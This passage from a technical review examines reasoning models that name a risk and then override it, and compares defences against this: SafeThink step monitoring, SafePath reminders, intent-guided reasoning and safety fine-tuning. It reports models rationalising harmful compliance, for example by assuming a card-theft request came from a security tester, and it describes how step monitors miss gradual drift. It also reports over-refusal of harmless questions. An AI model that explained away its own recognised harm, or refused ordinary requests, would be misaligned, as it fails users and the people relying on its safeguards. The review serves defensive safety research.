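Safety Context Amnesia describes benign reframing, which is the less common of the two main kinds of override in all five models. In a warning override, the model repeats the risk to the user in its answer, so it hasn't forgotten the risk or explained it away, but it treats the danger as something to mention instead of a reason to refuse. Restating the warning later in the trace might do little to prevent these overrides. If multimodal models follow the same pattern, amnesia is the wrong description for more than half of their overrides, but nobody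 has published the same breakdown for traces about images.

The judging is fairly well validated. Two human experts' labels correlated with the judge model's at 0.83 and 0.85 for Self-Jailbreak, and at 0.87 and 0.89 for safety. Gemini 3 Pro rated 90.4% of the 2,000 divisions into stages as correct, and both experts, who checked 200, put the figure above 90%. Most disagreements about the kind of override were between benign reframing and logical fallacy, so the large share of warning overrides is probably reliable. But a correlation doesn't show whether the judge finds too many overrides or too few. Sorting by stage could also hide late recognition if the software that divides a trace assigns a remark near the end to the risk-awareness stage.

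Mao and colleagues also ran the three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the trace adds risk, and it probably does. But if 80% of the 32B model's harmful answers were overrides, overrides occurred on about 33% of the prompts, while reasoning raised the harmful-answer rate by only 10.6 percentage points. Unless reasoning also turned many harmful answers into refusals, the model would have answered most of those prompts harmfully without a trace. The trace may then justify a harmful answer that was already likely, which fits the finding by Ri and colleagues that most prompts get the same kind of answer with and without thinking.

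### Overrides after training on mathematics and code

Many WildJailbreak prompts include a cover story, so a model that decides a request is fictional may only be accepting what the user wrote, not rationalising. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) avoids this problem by using StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests without a cover story, so any excuse in the trace must come from the model.

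The researchers compared nine reasoning models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with the ordinary models they were built from. Developers had trained the ordinary models further on subjects such as mathematics and code, which had nothing to do with safety. The attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% for the ordinary models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. In one family, s1.1, a thousand training examples were enough to produce the increase, and the researchers did not find the model's typical excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples.

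Between 20% and 60% of the successful attacks involved self-jailbreaking, which Yong and Bach define as reasoning that justifies helping with a request the model understands to be harmful. In one trace, s1.1-7B recognised that stealing customers' card details was a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences. In other traces, models assumed that the request was for a story, that helping might have good results, or that the act might be legal in another country. The researchers sorted 100 such traces from five models by hand and found that assumptions of harmless intent, hypothetical situations and good results were among the most common.

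The range of 20% to 60% is much lower than the 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the definitions differ. Mao and colleagues count every harmful answer after a named risk, while Yong and Bach require a sentence that rationalises helping, so they may not count a model that simply adds a disclaimer. Benign reframing alone made up 40.9% of DeepSeek-R1's overrides, or about 38% of all its harmful answers, which is within the 20% to 60% range. The models and prompts also differ, so this agreement may be a coincidence.

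Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to detect self-jailbreaking and checked its judgments against 250 traces, with nearly 8,300 sentences in total, that they had labelled by hand. This is a stronger check than most studies of overrides have. GPT-5 detected whether a trace contained self-jailbreaking with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall, and its F1 score for individual sentences was 89.7%.

Two of their choices affect the attack success rate. They fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, which may have stopped some models before they reconsidered. They also counted an answer as harmful if it scored above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 covers mostly unhelpful responses with a single useful detail. But the same rules applied to the ordinary models' answers, so these choices can't easily explain a gap of more than 55 points.

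In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace included a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers had the models classify requests as safe or unsafe, the models labeled them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. But every request in that test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would get a perfect score. The statements in the traces are better evidence that further training left the models' knowledge of harm in place, though it evidently made them much more willing to help.

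### What a rationalising sentence changes

To find out whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach looked at the hidden states of s1.1-7B. They derived two directions from the ordinary model it came from, one for compliance (the tendency to help) and one for perceived harmfulness. Each direction is the average hidden state under prompts that push the model one way, minus the average under prompts that push it the other way. The two directions are nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

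For every sentence in a trace, the researchers measured how far the hidden state moved along each direction. They then went back to the point just before a rationalising sentence, regenerated that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking, and measured the change again. The table gives the average changes over 102 hand-labelled cases.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
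|---|---|---|
| Original rationalising sentence | 3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

Everything before the sentence is identical in the two conditions, so the sentence itself must cause the difference. This is the most direct support for the idea behind Safety Context Amnesia, that a harmless reading changes how the model treats a risk it has already named, but the evidence comes from a model that can't see images. All six kinds of excuse lowered perceived harmfulness, from 1.9 for speculating about legal exceptions to 4.1 for assuming harmless intent.

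Yong and Bach found a change in hidden states, but they don't report whether the regenerated traces ended in refusals more often, which would show how many harmful answers the excuses cause. They did intervene after the excuse, by adding the perceived-harmfulness direction to the hidden states while the model continued writing. Without this, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Refusals became more common as the researchers strengthened the intervention. So the model can still refuse after the excuse if its hidden states represent the request as harmful enough. However, the paper reports the intervention only on harmful requests, and a strong enough intervention might make the model refuse any request.

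They also added rationalising sentences from s1.1-7B to harmful prompts for ordinary safety-trained models, and the ASR rose. An excuse can therefore make a harmful response more likely, at least when it is part of the prompt. But after brief safety training had made a version of s1.1-7B refuse reliably, about 37% of its safe outputs still contained a rationalising sentence. Whether an excuse leads to harm seems to depend on how inclined the model already was to comply.

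These measurements are also relevant to the conflicting probe results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which would make sense if the model represented the harm throughout and was never strongly inclined to refuse. In s1.1-7B, however, perceived harmfulness dropped at the rationalising sentences while compliance rose. The drops appeared whichever tokens the researchers used to derive the harmfulness direction. The absolute level is less certain, because the choice of tokens changed whether s1.1-7B appeared to perceive the requests as safe or unsafe before it began its trace.

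### When the model misses what the danger means

In many failures with images, the model never recognises a reason to refuse, so it doesn't need an excuse to continue. Xiao and colleagues study what they call cross-modal safety drift, in which a harmless-looking question becomes unsafe when combined with the picture. They read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, half to dangerous images from VLSBench and half to inputs from SIUO, where the image and the text are each harmless on their own. In 63% of the responses, including some from each half, the model engaged with the risky element but missed its meaning for safety. In one SIUO case, it wrote an enthusiastic post about eating 1,000 burgers in 24 hours and didn't mention the danger to health.

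A model can name a dangerous object without stating that the image or request is risky, so missing the danger is different from overriding a stated risk. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct also writes no reasoning trace, so it can't state a risk before it answers. A trace might have shown that some of the 63% were overrides, but the figure can't be used to estimate how common overrides are.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drift partly to weak attention. In the layers that most affect refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on the text, while harmful parts of the image received only 2.98% of the attention on the image. The comparison is uneven because an image has far more tokens than a short question. If the model spread its attention evenly, one word in a 15-token question would get 6.7%, and an object covering 3% of the image would get 3%. The 2.98% figure could therefore be due to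 the size of the harmful parts alone.

Their remedy, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), uses the model's good behaviour on harmful text to improve its behaviour on harmful images. It works in four steps:

1. Collect openly harmful text requests that the model refuses, and risky image–text inputs that it fails to refuse. Subtract the average hidden state of the failures from the average hidden state of the refusals. The result is a candidate vector v for each layer and token position.
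2. Add each candidate to the model's hidden states and measure the rise in a refusal score based on the next token. Choose the vector with the largest value of G, where G = rise on risky inputs − rise on harmless inputs.
3. Adjust this vector through training, with the model itself frozen. The training preserves the vector's effect on risky inputs and penalises any change it makes on harmless ones.
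4. Add the finished vector when the model answers a user.

Choosing by G matters because the vector that raises refusal the most on risky inputs also raises it on harmless ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the most selective vectors came from around layer 16, just before layers 19 to 30, where added vectors produce refusals most directly. Xiao and colleagues interpret these earlier vectors as a form of safety awareness that prompts the model to consider risk. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the vectors' position and selectivity.

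The table gives the share of unsafe responses, in per cent, without and with SRT.

| Test set | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | With SRT | Gemma-3-12B-IT | With SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | 46.70 | 19.76 | 68.86 | 23.35 |
| VLSBench | 34.09 | 1.47 | 69.43 | 2.96 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 43.10 | 23.10 | 68.69 | 20.10 |
| FigStep | 28.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| HoliSafe, harmless text with an unsafe image | 92.48 | 64.47 | 96.70 | 64.57 |

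The VLSBench result is the most impressive but also the least informative, because 300 VLSBench examples were used to make the vector. SIUO is a fairer test, and unsafe responses on it fell by more than half in both models. On HoliSafe, another set of image–text combinations, almost two thirds of responses were still unsafe.

SRT seems to do more than make the model refuse everything. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88%. General ability barely changed, with scores of 2,390 and 2,389 on MME, a broad test of image understanding. The similar result on MM-Vet is weaker evidence because Xiao and colleagues used all 217 of its examples as the harmless inputs in training.

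It is unclear whether SRT would prevent overrides. It strengthens a sense of danger that the model failed to get from the image, but in an override the model has already named the danger. Yong and Bach's steering experiment gives some reason for optimism, because strengthening perceived harmfulness restored refusals even after s1.1-7B had named the harm and made an excuse for helping. However, Xiao and colleagues tested only models without a reasoning trace, using a vector derived from the end of the user's prompt. In a reasoning model, hundreds of tokens separate that position from the answer, so the model could still explain the danger away before answering.

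## Keeping the warning in force while the model generates

A reasoning model can explain a danger away at any point before it answers, so some defences intervene while it is still writing. Most don't change the model's weights. A developer can check each step of the trace and correct the unsafe ones, place a safety reminder at the start, cut the trace short, or make the model weigh the risk before it plans an answer. Researchers have tested all four approaches on models that read images, but they measured harmful outputs and didn't count how often a model overrode its own warning, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether a defence keeps a warning in force.

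### SafeThink, step by step

Ghosal and colleagues built SafeThink around a safety reward model, a separate model that scores how safe a piece of text is. They used Llama-Guard-3 with scores from −1 to 1 and a threshold of 0. The procedure repeats for every step of the trace:

1. The model proposes a reasoning step.
2. The safety reward model scores the trace up to and including that step.
3. If the score is 0 or higher, the software keeps the step and the model goes on to the next one.
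4. If the score is below 0, the software discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model write three new candidates.
5. A candidate that reaches the threshold joins the trace together with the phrase, and the model conditions everything it writes later on both.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a front door with an alarm panel and asks how to get in without making a fuss. The text and scores in this four-step trace are invented.

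| Step | Text | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The photo shows a front door with an alarm panel. | 0.6 | Kept |
| 2 | The user wants to get in quietly, so I'll work out how to disable the panel. | −0.4 | Discarded |
| 2, rewritten | Wait, think safely. Nothing shows that the user lives here. | 0.5 | Kept |
| 3 | I shouldn't explain how to get past an alarm. | 0.8 | Kept |
| 4 | I can suggest calling the alarm company. | 0.9 | Kept |

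The other two candidates for step 2 might have scored −0.1 and 0.2. The paper's description of the algorithm doesn't specify what happens if all three fall below the threshold. One insertion isn't always enough. In an example from HADES, the model treated the picture as a metaphor for the harmful request after the first "Wait, think safely", and began to refuse only after the second.

Suppose instead that the trace opens by noting that this could be a break-in (0.7), then reasons that the user is probably locked out (0.4), that general facts about alarms are harmless (0.2) and that a short explanation will do (0.1). The warning loses force with each step, but no step scores below 0, so SafeThink never intervenes. The harmful details could then appear for the first time in the answer, which SafeThink doesn't check.

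*SafeChain* (2025), a study of text-only reasoning models, gives some idea of how many unsafe answers follow a safe trace. It used Llama-Guard to judge the traces and answers of DeepSeek's R1 models separately. On WildJailbreak, both the trace and the answer were unsafe in 36.5% of outputs, and only the answer was unsafe in 6.5%. A monitor that corrected every unsafe trace would therefore still miss about 15% of the unsafe answers. On StrongREJECT, it would miss about 5%.

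The scorer may also miss dangers that are visible only in the picture. In the experiment that set the threshold, Ghosal and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-Guard-3, which accepts only text, so it can detect such a danger only if the trace describes it.

### Choosing the phrase

The researchers drew 500 validation inputs from the four collections on which they later tested SafeThink. They showed GPT-4 unsafe traces from this set and asked it for corrections of one to five tokens. They then compared the suggestions by how often the next step was safe and how far the phrase moved the model from its usual behaviour.

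Let x′ be the input and the trace so far, s a candidate phrase, and π the model's probability distribution over the next step z. The change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(s) = Σ_z π(z | x′, s) log [π(z | x′, s) ÷ π(z | x′)]

It is zero if the phrase changes nothing, and it grows as the phrase makes unlikely steps likely. The aim is to choose the phrase with the smallest D(s) among those that satisfy

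P(score of next step ≥ τ | x′, s) ≥ ρ

Here τ is the score threshold and ρ is the minimum acceptable probability of a safe step. The selection rule later in the paper compares the probability of a safe step with τ instead of ρ. Since τ is 0 and no probability is negative, every phrase would pass, and the rule would select an empty phrase because its divergence is zero.

For example, suppose "Wait, think again" gives a 15% chance of a safe step with a divergence of 0.2, and "Wait, think safely" gives 85% with a divergence of 0.5. With ρ at 80%, the rule picks "Wait, think safely", but the printed version of the rule picks "Wait, think again".

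The mistake is probably only in the notation, because the chosen phrase, "Wait, think safely", had the highest safety score of those compared, with a low divergence. Phrases with an instruction to think again but no mention of safety stayed below the threshold. So the benefit comes from the reference to safety, and an interruption alone isn't enough.

### Fewer harmful outputs, little lost accuracy

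With SafeThink, LlamaV-o1's attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakV-28K fell from 63.33% to 5.74%, and R1-Onevision's on HADES fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Accuracy on MathVista barely changed, from 65.20% to 65.00%. The other four models tested improved by similar proportions. Replacing Llama-Guard-3 with another safety classifier, Qwen-Guard-3, gave similar results, so the method probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one classifier.

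Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 improved safety only slightly, but it lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista from 65.0% to 61.4% and LlamaV-o1's from 64.7% to 60.5%. A stricter monitor interrupts harmless reasoning more often. A score above 0 also doesn't guarantee safety, since GPT-4 judged only about 90% of VLAA-Thinker's responses in that range to be safe.

The attack success rate (ASR) may overstate SafeThink's benefit because it counts harmful text in the reasoning trace as well as in the answer. SafeThink deletes such text from the trace, so it would lower the ASR even if the answers stayed the same. This can't explain the whole reduction, since a harmful answer would still count, but a separate rate for answers would be more useful.

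MathVista is also an easy test of side effects. Few questions about charts and triangles sound dangerous, so they would rarely trigger the monitor. The result doesn't show how SafeThink treats harmless questions that do sound dangerous, such as one about a kitchen knife.

### Why the first few steps are enough

Resampling alone didn't work in the earlier experiment, even with up to 20 candidate steps. If each draw has a 1% chance of being safe, 20 draws give only a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% chance of at least one safe step. With the phrase added before sampling, the best candidate could cross the threshold with as few as two draws. This would be likely if, for example, the phrase raised the chance of a safe step to 70% (1 − 0.3² = 91%). The models could still write safe steps but almost never did so without the phrase.

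Ghosal and colleagues then let SafeThink intervene only in the first m steps. They tested LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision on HADES and OpenVLThinker on FigStep. In all three tests, the ASR fell steeply within the first three steps, often within two, and then levelled off. In a summary for the ICML conference, they conclude that early reasoning sets the direction for everything after it.

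SafeThink intervenes only when a score drops below the threshold, so the traces it rescued in these tests must have turned unsafe within the first few steps. If most of the harm had come from sound warnings that faded later, the early steps would have scored as safe, SafeThink would not have intervened, and switching it off after step three would have left most of the harm in place. Late fading could explain some of the remaining failures, but not most of the original ones.

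The experiment can't show that later intervention would have failed, because a harmful step in the trace counts towards the ASR even if a late correction produces a refusal. A fairer test would switch the monitor on only after step three and count harmful answers. The inputs also matter, because HADES, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K contain many openly harmful requests. The researchers didn't use VLSBench, where the text is harmless and a model has more chance to start safely and then drift.

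Even so, the monitor's corrections in the first three steps usually lasted for the rest of the trace. An early sentence about safety can keep its effect, at least when the next step is also safe and adds reasons to refuse.

### A fixed reminder at the start

Starting the trace with a safety reminder takes less compute than running a monitor. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". In the zero-shot version, the software inserts the phrase and the model continues from there. In the tuned version, training teaches the model to write the phrase itself in response to harmful prompts. This training covers only those eight tokens and took 1.5 minutes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

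*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) helps explain why so little text can have an effect. In the text models it studied, safety training changed the model's probabilities mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. Even models without safety training gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers started the answer with a refusal. Much of the protection therefore comes from the opening of an answer, and the model is less protected after that.

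SafePath worked well on text-only models. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the harmful-answer rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 9.8% with the inserted phrase and to 0.0% after tuning. With the inserted phrase, average accuracy on three reasoning tests barely changed, from 62.7% to 62.2%, because a gain on a science test offset a drop from 90.4% to 80.6% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

Jeung and colleagues also tried putting a reminder at the end of the trace. On StrongREJECT, the rate of harmful answers was 30.4 percentage points higher with the late reminder than with the early one in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 18.1 points higher in the 8B model. Their other results imply that the late reminder lowered the rate only from about 49% to 45% in the 7B model and from about 37% to 28% in the 8B model. Yin and colleagues found that a refusal signal survived until the last few tokens in these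 same models. If the models had been inclined to refuse until then, a reminder at that point should arguably have helped more. However, the early and late reminders were also worded differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

After tuning, the model sometimes repeated the phrase in the middle of a trace, although the training had placed it only at the start. It wrote the phrase an average of 0.22 times per mathematics problem, 1.71 times per StrongREJECT prompt and more than eight times under a jailbreak called PAIR. PAIR still succeeded 26.3% of the time, down from 95.0% for the original model, which shows that a model can write a safety reminder repeatedly and still comply with a harmful request.

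The wording of the opening matters a lot. The researchers trained two other versions of the 8B model, one to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" and the other to begin by saying that it couldn't answer for safety reasons. The table gives results in per cent. BeaverTails is a set of harmful questions.

| Opening taught in training | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Accuracy, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
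| None | 36.2 | 90.4 |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7 | 84.0 |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7 | 47.6 |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 2.0 | 75.8 |

The version of the model trained to write the early warning "I think it's a harmful request" rarely went on to give a harmful answer. But it also wrote the warning for harmless questions and then stopped working on them, which made the warning less useful. In one example, it refused a problem about converting currency.

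### Cutting the reasoning short

If a reasoning trace can lead a model to abandon a refusal, removing the trace should make its answers safer. *SafeChain* tested this with an empty trace, called ZeroThink, and with a one-sentence trace stating that the model can answer without much thought, called LessThink. With ZeroThink, the share of safe answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak. Forcing the model to reason for much longer than usual raised the shares less, to 42.2% and 52.0%.

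In tests by Jeung and colleagues, an empty reasoning trace lowered the same model's average accuracy on the three reasoning tests from 65.3% to 47.3%, so this way of making the model safer is of little use to someone who needs it to reason.

With images, the method loses accuracy and gains much less safety. Ghosal and colleagues compared it with zero-shot SafePath and SafeThink on six multimodal reasoning models. The table gives averages across the models, but the times cover only five of them and were measured on jailbreak inputs.

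| Defence | ASR, JailbreakV-28K (%) | ASR, HADES (%) | MathVista accuracy (%) | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 53.3 | 63.5 | 7.6 |
| Empty trace | 31.1 | 47.3 | 54.4 | 4.6 |
| One-sentence trace | 31.8 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 5.2 |
| SafePath, inserted phrase | 31.8 | 34.2 | 60.9 | 7.3 |
| SafeThink | 5.3 | 4.4 | 63.5 | 7.9 |

The weak result for empty traces suggests that the written reasoning isn't the main source of harm in some of these models. Vision-R1's ASR on HADES was 61.96% normally and 60.98% with an empty trace. Its response time on the timed inputs fell by about half, so it does seem to have written less. Most of its harmful answers probably didn't depend on a trace that overrode a warning. R1-Onevision's result is harder to interpret. Its time fell only from 7.62 to 6.69 seconds, so it may have kept reasoning inside the answer.

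SafePath did better on HADES, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded. Two examples from Ghosal and colleagues show how the reminder fails. In one, the trace began with the safety phrase, followed by a statement that the activity in the image was a serious crime and then a list of steps for carrying it out. In the other, an acknowledgment that the request could be dangerous was followed by "but". Both are overrides that happened immediately after a reminder to think about safety. The researchers chose these examples to show a rival method failing, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

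SafeThink's advantage over SafePath could come from using a different phrase, inserting it when a problem appears, drawing several candidates, or checking that the next step is safe. The sampling experiment shows that the phrase is necessary, but the comparison can't separate the effects of timing and checking. The extra time may also be larger in normal use. On jailbreak inputs, short refusals save time that partly offsets the scoring, but harmless questions would bring no such saving.

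### Listing the harmless and the risky intent

Dong and colleagues designed Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning for cases of Safety Context Amnesia, in which a harmless reading of the request makes the model lose track of the danger. Their method states the danger before the reasoning trace begins and makes the model decide what to do about it.

A small helper model does the first part. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Instruct for this on 3,881 image–text inputs. For each input, GPT-4o had written a harmless intent and a risky one, with the visual evidence for each. Human annotators checked 200 of these and accepted 95.5% of the harmless intents and 94.0% of the risky ones. The helper uses the user's question only to find the relevant parts of the image and doesn't answer it.

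The target model then receives both intents along with the original input, and has to follow two instructions:

1. Restate the harmless intent and the risky intent.
2. Ask whether it can fulfil the request while avoiding the risky intent, and explain why.

The target model answers the harmless intent if it can do so without helping the harmful one. Otherwise, it refuses and cites the risk. For example, given a picture of a hooded figure at a screen and a vague question about using information efficiently, the helper might list software development and hacking as possible intents. The target model then has to decide whether it can help with software without helping a hacker.

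The table gives the defence success rate (DSR) in per cent, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | VLSBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 29.34, 77.33 | 83.30, 89.67 | 46.22, 68.89 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 17.34, 65.34 | 40.00, 76.34 | 14.67, 57.33 |
| GPT-4o | 43.33, 81.33 | 84.00, 92.67 | 57.11, 86.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.33, 75.25 | 76.67, 80.33 | 65.33, 83.78 |
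| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.66, 64.50 | 66.67, 81.66 | 52.40, 76.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.66, 84.33 | 86.00, 94.67 | 74.73, 86.44 |

For the two open models, the gains are largest on VLSBench, which is encouraging because the method was designed for such inputs. The method works through prompts, so it can also protect closed models whose traces a developer can't edit.

Ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, suggest that the instructions matter more than the trained helper. On the self-harm inputs from VLSBench, Qwen3-VL-Thinking's DSR was 28.6% without a defence, 78.5% with a prompt asking for the two intents, and 95.4% with the trained helper. The prompt alone provided three quarters of the gain. A helper trained on only 776 examples reached 74.5%, less than the prompt did, so a developer with little training data could skip the helper. In a separate ablation, listing the intents without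 asking whether they conflict helped less than the full method, so the model needs to name the risk and also have a rule for acting on it.

These ablations cover only self-harm and violence, where the method works unusually well. With the helper, Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored 95.4% and 96.8% on those two categories but 77.33% across all six. If the ablations used the same inputs as the main test, the model averaged about 68% on the other four.

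GPT-4o loses little general ability with the method. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of varied questions about images, fell from 63.1 to 62.4. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 2.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.8. GPT-4o's time per query rose 27%, from 12.68 to 16.12 seconds. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, GPT-4o fell from 91.6 to 89.5. But XSTest has no images, so it doesn't measure how often the method makes a model refuse a harmless question because of the picture.

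One of the paper's own examples shows why that matters. A user asked about creative uses for some small white tablets in blister packs. GPT-4o acknowledged that the picture was ambiguous and that the question might be harmless, then refused because the tablets could suggest drug misuse. The test set counts this refusal as a success, but it may have failed a user who only wanted to use expired vitamins in a craft project.

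A mistake in the opposite direction could be worse, because the target model is instructed to ignore the risk features and answer fully when it finds no conflict. If it has misjudged the request, following those instructions means overriding the warning.

### A defended model that scored worse

Dong and colleagues also tested their method against VisCRA, a jailbreak that exploits visual reasoning. Most models improved, but Qwen3-VL-Thinking's DSR on illegal activity dropped from 86.90% to 42.27%. Its DSR also dropped on fraud, privacy and physical harm, and rose only on hate speech and malware.

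The researchers blame the evaluator, GPT-4o, because 87 of 100 responses it had marked as failures by the tested model were explicit refusals. The model offered a safe alternative in 66 of these refusals and added warnings or sources of support in the other 21. Some of the remaining 13 responses were harmful.

The figures are consistent with this explanation. With the defence on, GPT-4o counted 57.73% of the illegal-activity outputs as failures. If 87% of those were refusals, the true DSR would be about 92%, which is higher than the figure without the defence. The fall in DSR would disappear if at least 77% of the failures were refusals, provided that GPT-4o did not also count refusals as failures in the undefended outputs.

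There are good reasons to doubt this explanation, though. The paper doesn't show that the 100 outputs came from the illegal-activity category, or even from the VisCRA test. The researchers didn't publish a matching check of the undefended outputs, or of outputs that GPT-4o had marked as safe. They compared three evaluators, which agreed closely, but only on HADES and with three models that didn't include Qwen3-VL-Thinking, the model they suspect the evaluator misjudged. InternVL2.5's scores also fell in three categories, including from 85.06% to 61.91% for fraud, and it isn't a reasoning model, so it wouldn't be expected to write long refusals.

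Misjudged refusals probably account for much of the fall, but the evidence can't rule out a real loss of safety. If they account for all of it, GPT-4o is a poor judge of this model's defended outputs, and the other results for Qwen3-VL-Thinking are unreliable too. Human raters could settle the question by judging a sample of outputs from both conditions without knowing which were defended.

### Which method to use

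The results of the two main studies can't be compared directly. Both tested LLaVA-CoT on HADES, but without any defence Ghosal and colleagues found an ASR of 26.85%, while the DSR reported by Dong and colleagues implies an ASR of 60%. A rough comparison is possible because both groups also tested AdaShield, an older defence that prompts the model to inspect the image for danger before following instructions. Ghosal and colleagues' results show an ASR of 10.93% with AdaShield and 2.04% with SafeThink. Dong and colleagues' results give 32.67% with AdaShield and 23.66% with Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning. This comparison favours SafeThink on HADES, but it covers only one model and one test set, and SafeThink has no published result on VLSBench.

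The choice also depends on how much of the system a developer controls and where the danger usually lies.

| Method | When to choose it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| SafeThink | The developer can read and edit the trace, and the harm tends to show up in it early | Each step sounds harmless, the harm appears only in the answer, or the scorer can't see the danger in the picture |
| Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning | The model is closed, or harmless wording often accompanies a dangerous picture | The helper misses the risk, the model wrongly finds no conflict, or an ambiguous picture leads to over-refusal |
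| SafePath | The developer can start the trace but can't afford a monitor | The model writes the reminder and complies anyway |
| Empty or very short trace | The task needs little reasoning, and tests show that this particular model is safer without it | Accuracy drops, and many multimodal models stay unsafe |

For overrides, SafeThink is most likely to help when the model replaces a warning with an openly harmful plan, because the scorer can detect the plan. Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning is better suited to traces that reinterpret the danger as innocent, because the model has to address the risky reading before it settles on a harmless one. A developer who controls the whole system could use both, having the model list the intents at the start and monitoring its trace and answer. Neither study tested that combination, and listing the risky intent could cause false alarms, because a trace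 that describes a danger in order to refuse may look unsafe to a text classifier.

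## Training models to act on their own warnings

A decoding defence must run on every request, whereas training changes the model's weights so that the model refuses after it has written a warning. Some methods train on complete example traces that end safely. Others correct a trace at the point where it abandons its warning, or teach the model to prefer the safer of two reasoning steps. Researchers have tested three of the methods below with images and the rest only with text. All the studies measure how often the final output is harmful, but none reports an override rate before and after training in its main results.

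### Reasoning can make answers safer

Training a model to reason about safety makes sense only if reasoning can help. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal reasoning models on five safety test sets. Nine of the models have a known base model and three of the sets contain jailbreak inputs, which gives 27 comparisons. The reasoning model had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than its base model in 26 of them, by about 10 percentage points on average.

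Results were mixed on SIUO, where the picture and the text are each harmless alone. Three reasoning models scored more than 10 points higher than their base models, two scored more than 10 points lower, and the other four changed little. In one example, a user who was very cold asked for the warmest spot in a fire to put their hands in. Kimi-VL recommended the flames. Kimi-VL-Thinking noted the danger in its trace and warned of severe burns in its answer, but it also named the hottest part of the fire.

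Lou and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can help a model find hidden risks. Their results on MSSBench, which pairs safe and unsafe scenes, suggest that the improvement comes partly from general caution. Mixed-R1, one of the three models that gained on SIUO, handled 45.67% of the unsafe chat scenes correctly, compared with 10.67% for its base model, but its score on the safe scenes fell from 93.33% to 66.33%. The other two models showed the same trade-off to a lesser degree. In all three, the gain on unsafe scenes was larger than the loss on safe ones, so reasoning did seem to help.

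### Training on safe example traces

To strengthen this behaviour, Lou and colleagues built a training set called TiS:

1. They took images, questions and short answers from two existing safety datasets, VLGuard and SPA-VL, and rewrote the unsafe answers.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described each image in words, because the model used in the next step reads only text.
3. DeepSeek-R1 received the description, the question, the answer and safety rules for that type of risk, and wrote a trace leading to the answer.
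4. DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators removed traces that were inconsistent with the answer.

The paper gives the size of TiS as 4,394 examples, but the categories add up to 3,417. The difference of 977 equals the number of harmless examples, so the total probably counts them twice.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which makes the example text more probable by minimising this loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, text, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

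Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example's trace and answer. The researchers trained R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT, then repeated the training without the traces. The table gives the results in per cent. Lower scores are safer on the first three sets, and higher scores are safer on the last two.

| Test set | R1-Onevision | Answers only | Traces and answers | LLaVA-CoT | Answers only | Traces and answers |
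|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 72.20 | 20.80 | 15.80 | 84.80 | 28.60 | 12.20 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 79.57 | 16.37 | 21.79 | 72.26 | 6.67 | 8.87 |
| JailbreakV-28K, small version | 32.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 33.57 | 2.14 | 0.00 |
| SIUO | 17.31 | 63.47 | 71.26 | 26.95 | 67.66 | 74.85 |
| MSSBench | 48.94 | 63.92 | 66.31 | 51.67 | 53.96 | 59.17 |

The improvement is large, but most of it doesn't depend on the traces. Training on answers alone produced 91% of R1-Onevision's improvement on FigStep and 77% of LLaVA-CoT's. On MM-SafetyBench, both models were safer when trained without the traces, apparently because longer reasoning sometimes led them to classify a harmful request as neutral. The traces helped more on SIUO and MSSBench, where the model has to infer the danger. They also kept the models reasoning, whereas training on answers alone tended to produce bare refusals.

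A model that refused everything would score 50% on MSSBench, so both models learned to distinguish safe scenes from unsafe ones. The comparison doesn't include mathematics or general image understanding, so it doesn't show whether the training made the models worse at either.

### Safe traces with harmful answers

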